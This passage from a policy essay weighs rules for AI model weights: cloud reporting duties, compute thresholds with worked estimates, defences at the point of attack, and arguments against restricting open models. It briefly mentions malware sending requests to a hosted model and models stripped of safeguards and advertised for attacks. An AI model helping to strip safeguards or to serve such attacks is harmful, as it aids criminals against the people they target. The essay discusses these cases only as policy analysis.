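The largest models make this approach more practical. A model with a trillion weights needs a rack of expensive processors, so many users have to rent the hardware or pay someone else to run the model. The Russian-linked malware LameHug sent its requests to a model on Hugging Face, which might have been able to spot them. Rules could also require hosts to remove stripped models advertised for attacks, which Hugging Face currently does only occasionally. A host can enforce these rules whether the model is a base model, a stripped one or an ordinary chatbot.

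The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who rented computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, payments and internet addresses.

These rules would probably have missed the training that matters most for a stolen base model. The order's default threshold was 10^26 operations. For an ordinary model, a rough estimate of the computation is

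operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

The 30-billion-weight base model that learned to repair software faults after light fine-tuning needed 6.33 billion tokens for it, which gives

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (6.33 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21.

A reporting rule low enough to catch a training job nearly 90,000 times below the threshold would also catch a huge number of innocent jobs. Identity checks on anyone who rents a large cluster seem more useful, because the provider doesn't have to guess what a customer is training.

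Duties on hosts would not affect someone who runs a small model on a laptop, or a state that steals a frontier model and runs it in its own data centres. Criminals can also move to a host in a country without such duties. The duties would mainly hinder people who want to run a large model but have neither their own hardware nor access to a host in such a country.

### Defences at the point of attack

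A government can also protect the likely targets, as both American orders do in part. The 2023 order called for a system to screen purchases of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences, and told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that took part. The 2026 order sets up a clearinghouse in which government and industry find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate the fixes. It also directs officials to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A separate part prioritizes prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

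Narayanan and Kapoor favour defences of this kind because they work whatever tool the attacker uses, and that includes a stolen base model.

Defences at the point of attack give incomplete protection. Screening DNA orders doesn't stop a chemical weapon, or a biological one grown from a natural sample. A clearinghouse can send a hospital a software fix, but someone at the hospital still has to install it, and attackers may need only a few days to exploit the flaw. These defences are worth having under either view, but they don't remove the reason to guard a model that could find thousands of new flaws.

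### The case against rules on models

Duties attached to the model would probably fall heavily on open research. The US government agency NTIA credits public weights with bringing less wealthy groups into AI research and reducing the control of a few large developers. Much of the evidence about base models comes from published ones such as Qwen, Llama and Olmo, so restrictions on publishing them would also make their risks harder to study. According to an article in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to verify every user's identity, which would end open access while doing little to prevent domestic misuse.

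The EU reduces this burden by exempting free and open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. California's threshold leaves out most academic models because they use far too little computing power.

These thresholds are easy to apply but don't measure danger. By the same rough estimate as before, an ordinary model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, while California would not count it as a frontier model. A model's knowledge of viruses doesn't change at either threshold. The 2023 order addressed part of the problem by setting a threshold of 10^23 operations, 1,000 times lower than its general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

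A compute threshold can cover a product but not the base model it was made from. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10^25 operations and post-training another 2 × 10^25. The finished model exceeds the threshold, but on a literal reading the base model does not, although a thief who took it would have the results of more than 80% of the computation. The developer would still be a frontier developer, because it intended to pass the threshold.

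Critics also argue that the evidence of added risk is weak. Kapoor and colleagues found that most early studies of open models did not fully assess this risk, and there appears to be no public case of a serious crime committed using a base language model without further training. California's law partly allows for this objection by excluding harm from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A developer can therefore discount information found in a textbook but not information available only from a rival's chatbot, which prevents companies from excusing each new model by pointing to the last one.

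The critics make a convincing case against a general ban on publishing base models, because a ban would clearly hinder research and there is little evidence of harm. Their case is weak against a duty to guard unreleased weights, which wouldn't affect researchers who never had access to them. Testing before publication is also reasonable for a base model with strong evidence of dangerous ability, since the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards.

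American courts may limit what legislators can do. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech but would still build free-speech protections into any licensing system. Rules requiring companies to secure weights they want to keep secret would probably raise fewer of these problems, because such rules don't stop anyone from publishing.

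Without detailed rules, much depends on lawsuits filed after harm has occurred. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law, under which courts consider whether a company took reasonable care, to product liability. Product liability is a poor fit when the company has only stored a model, used it internally or published its weights. Negligence could apply at any of these stages, including to a developer that left a base model poorly guarded. But Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and so wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are looking for risks.
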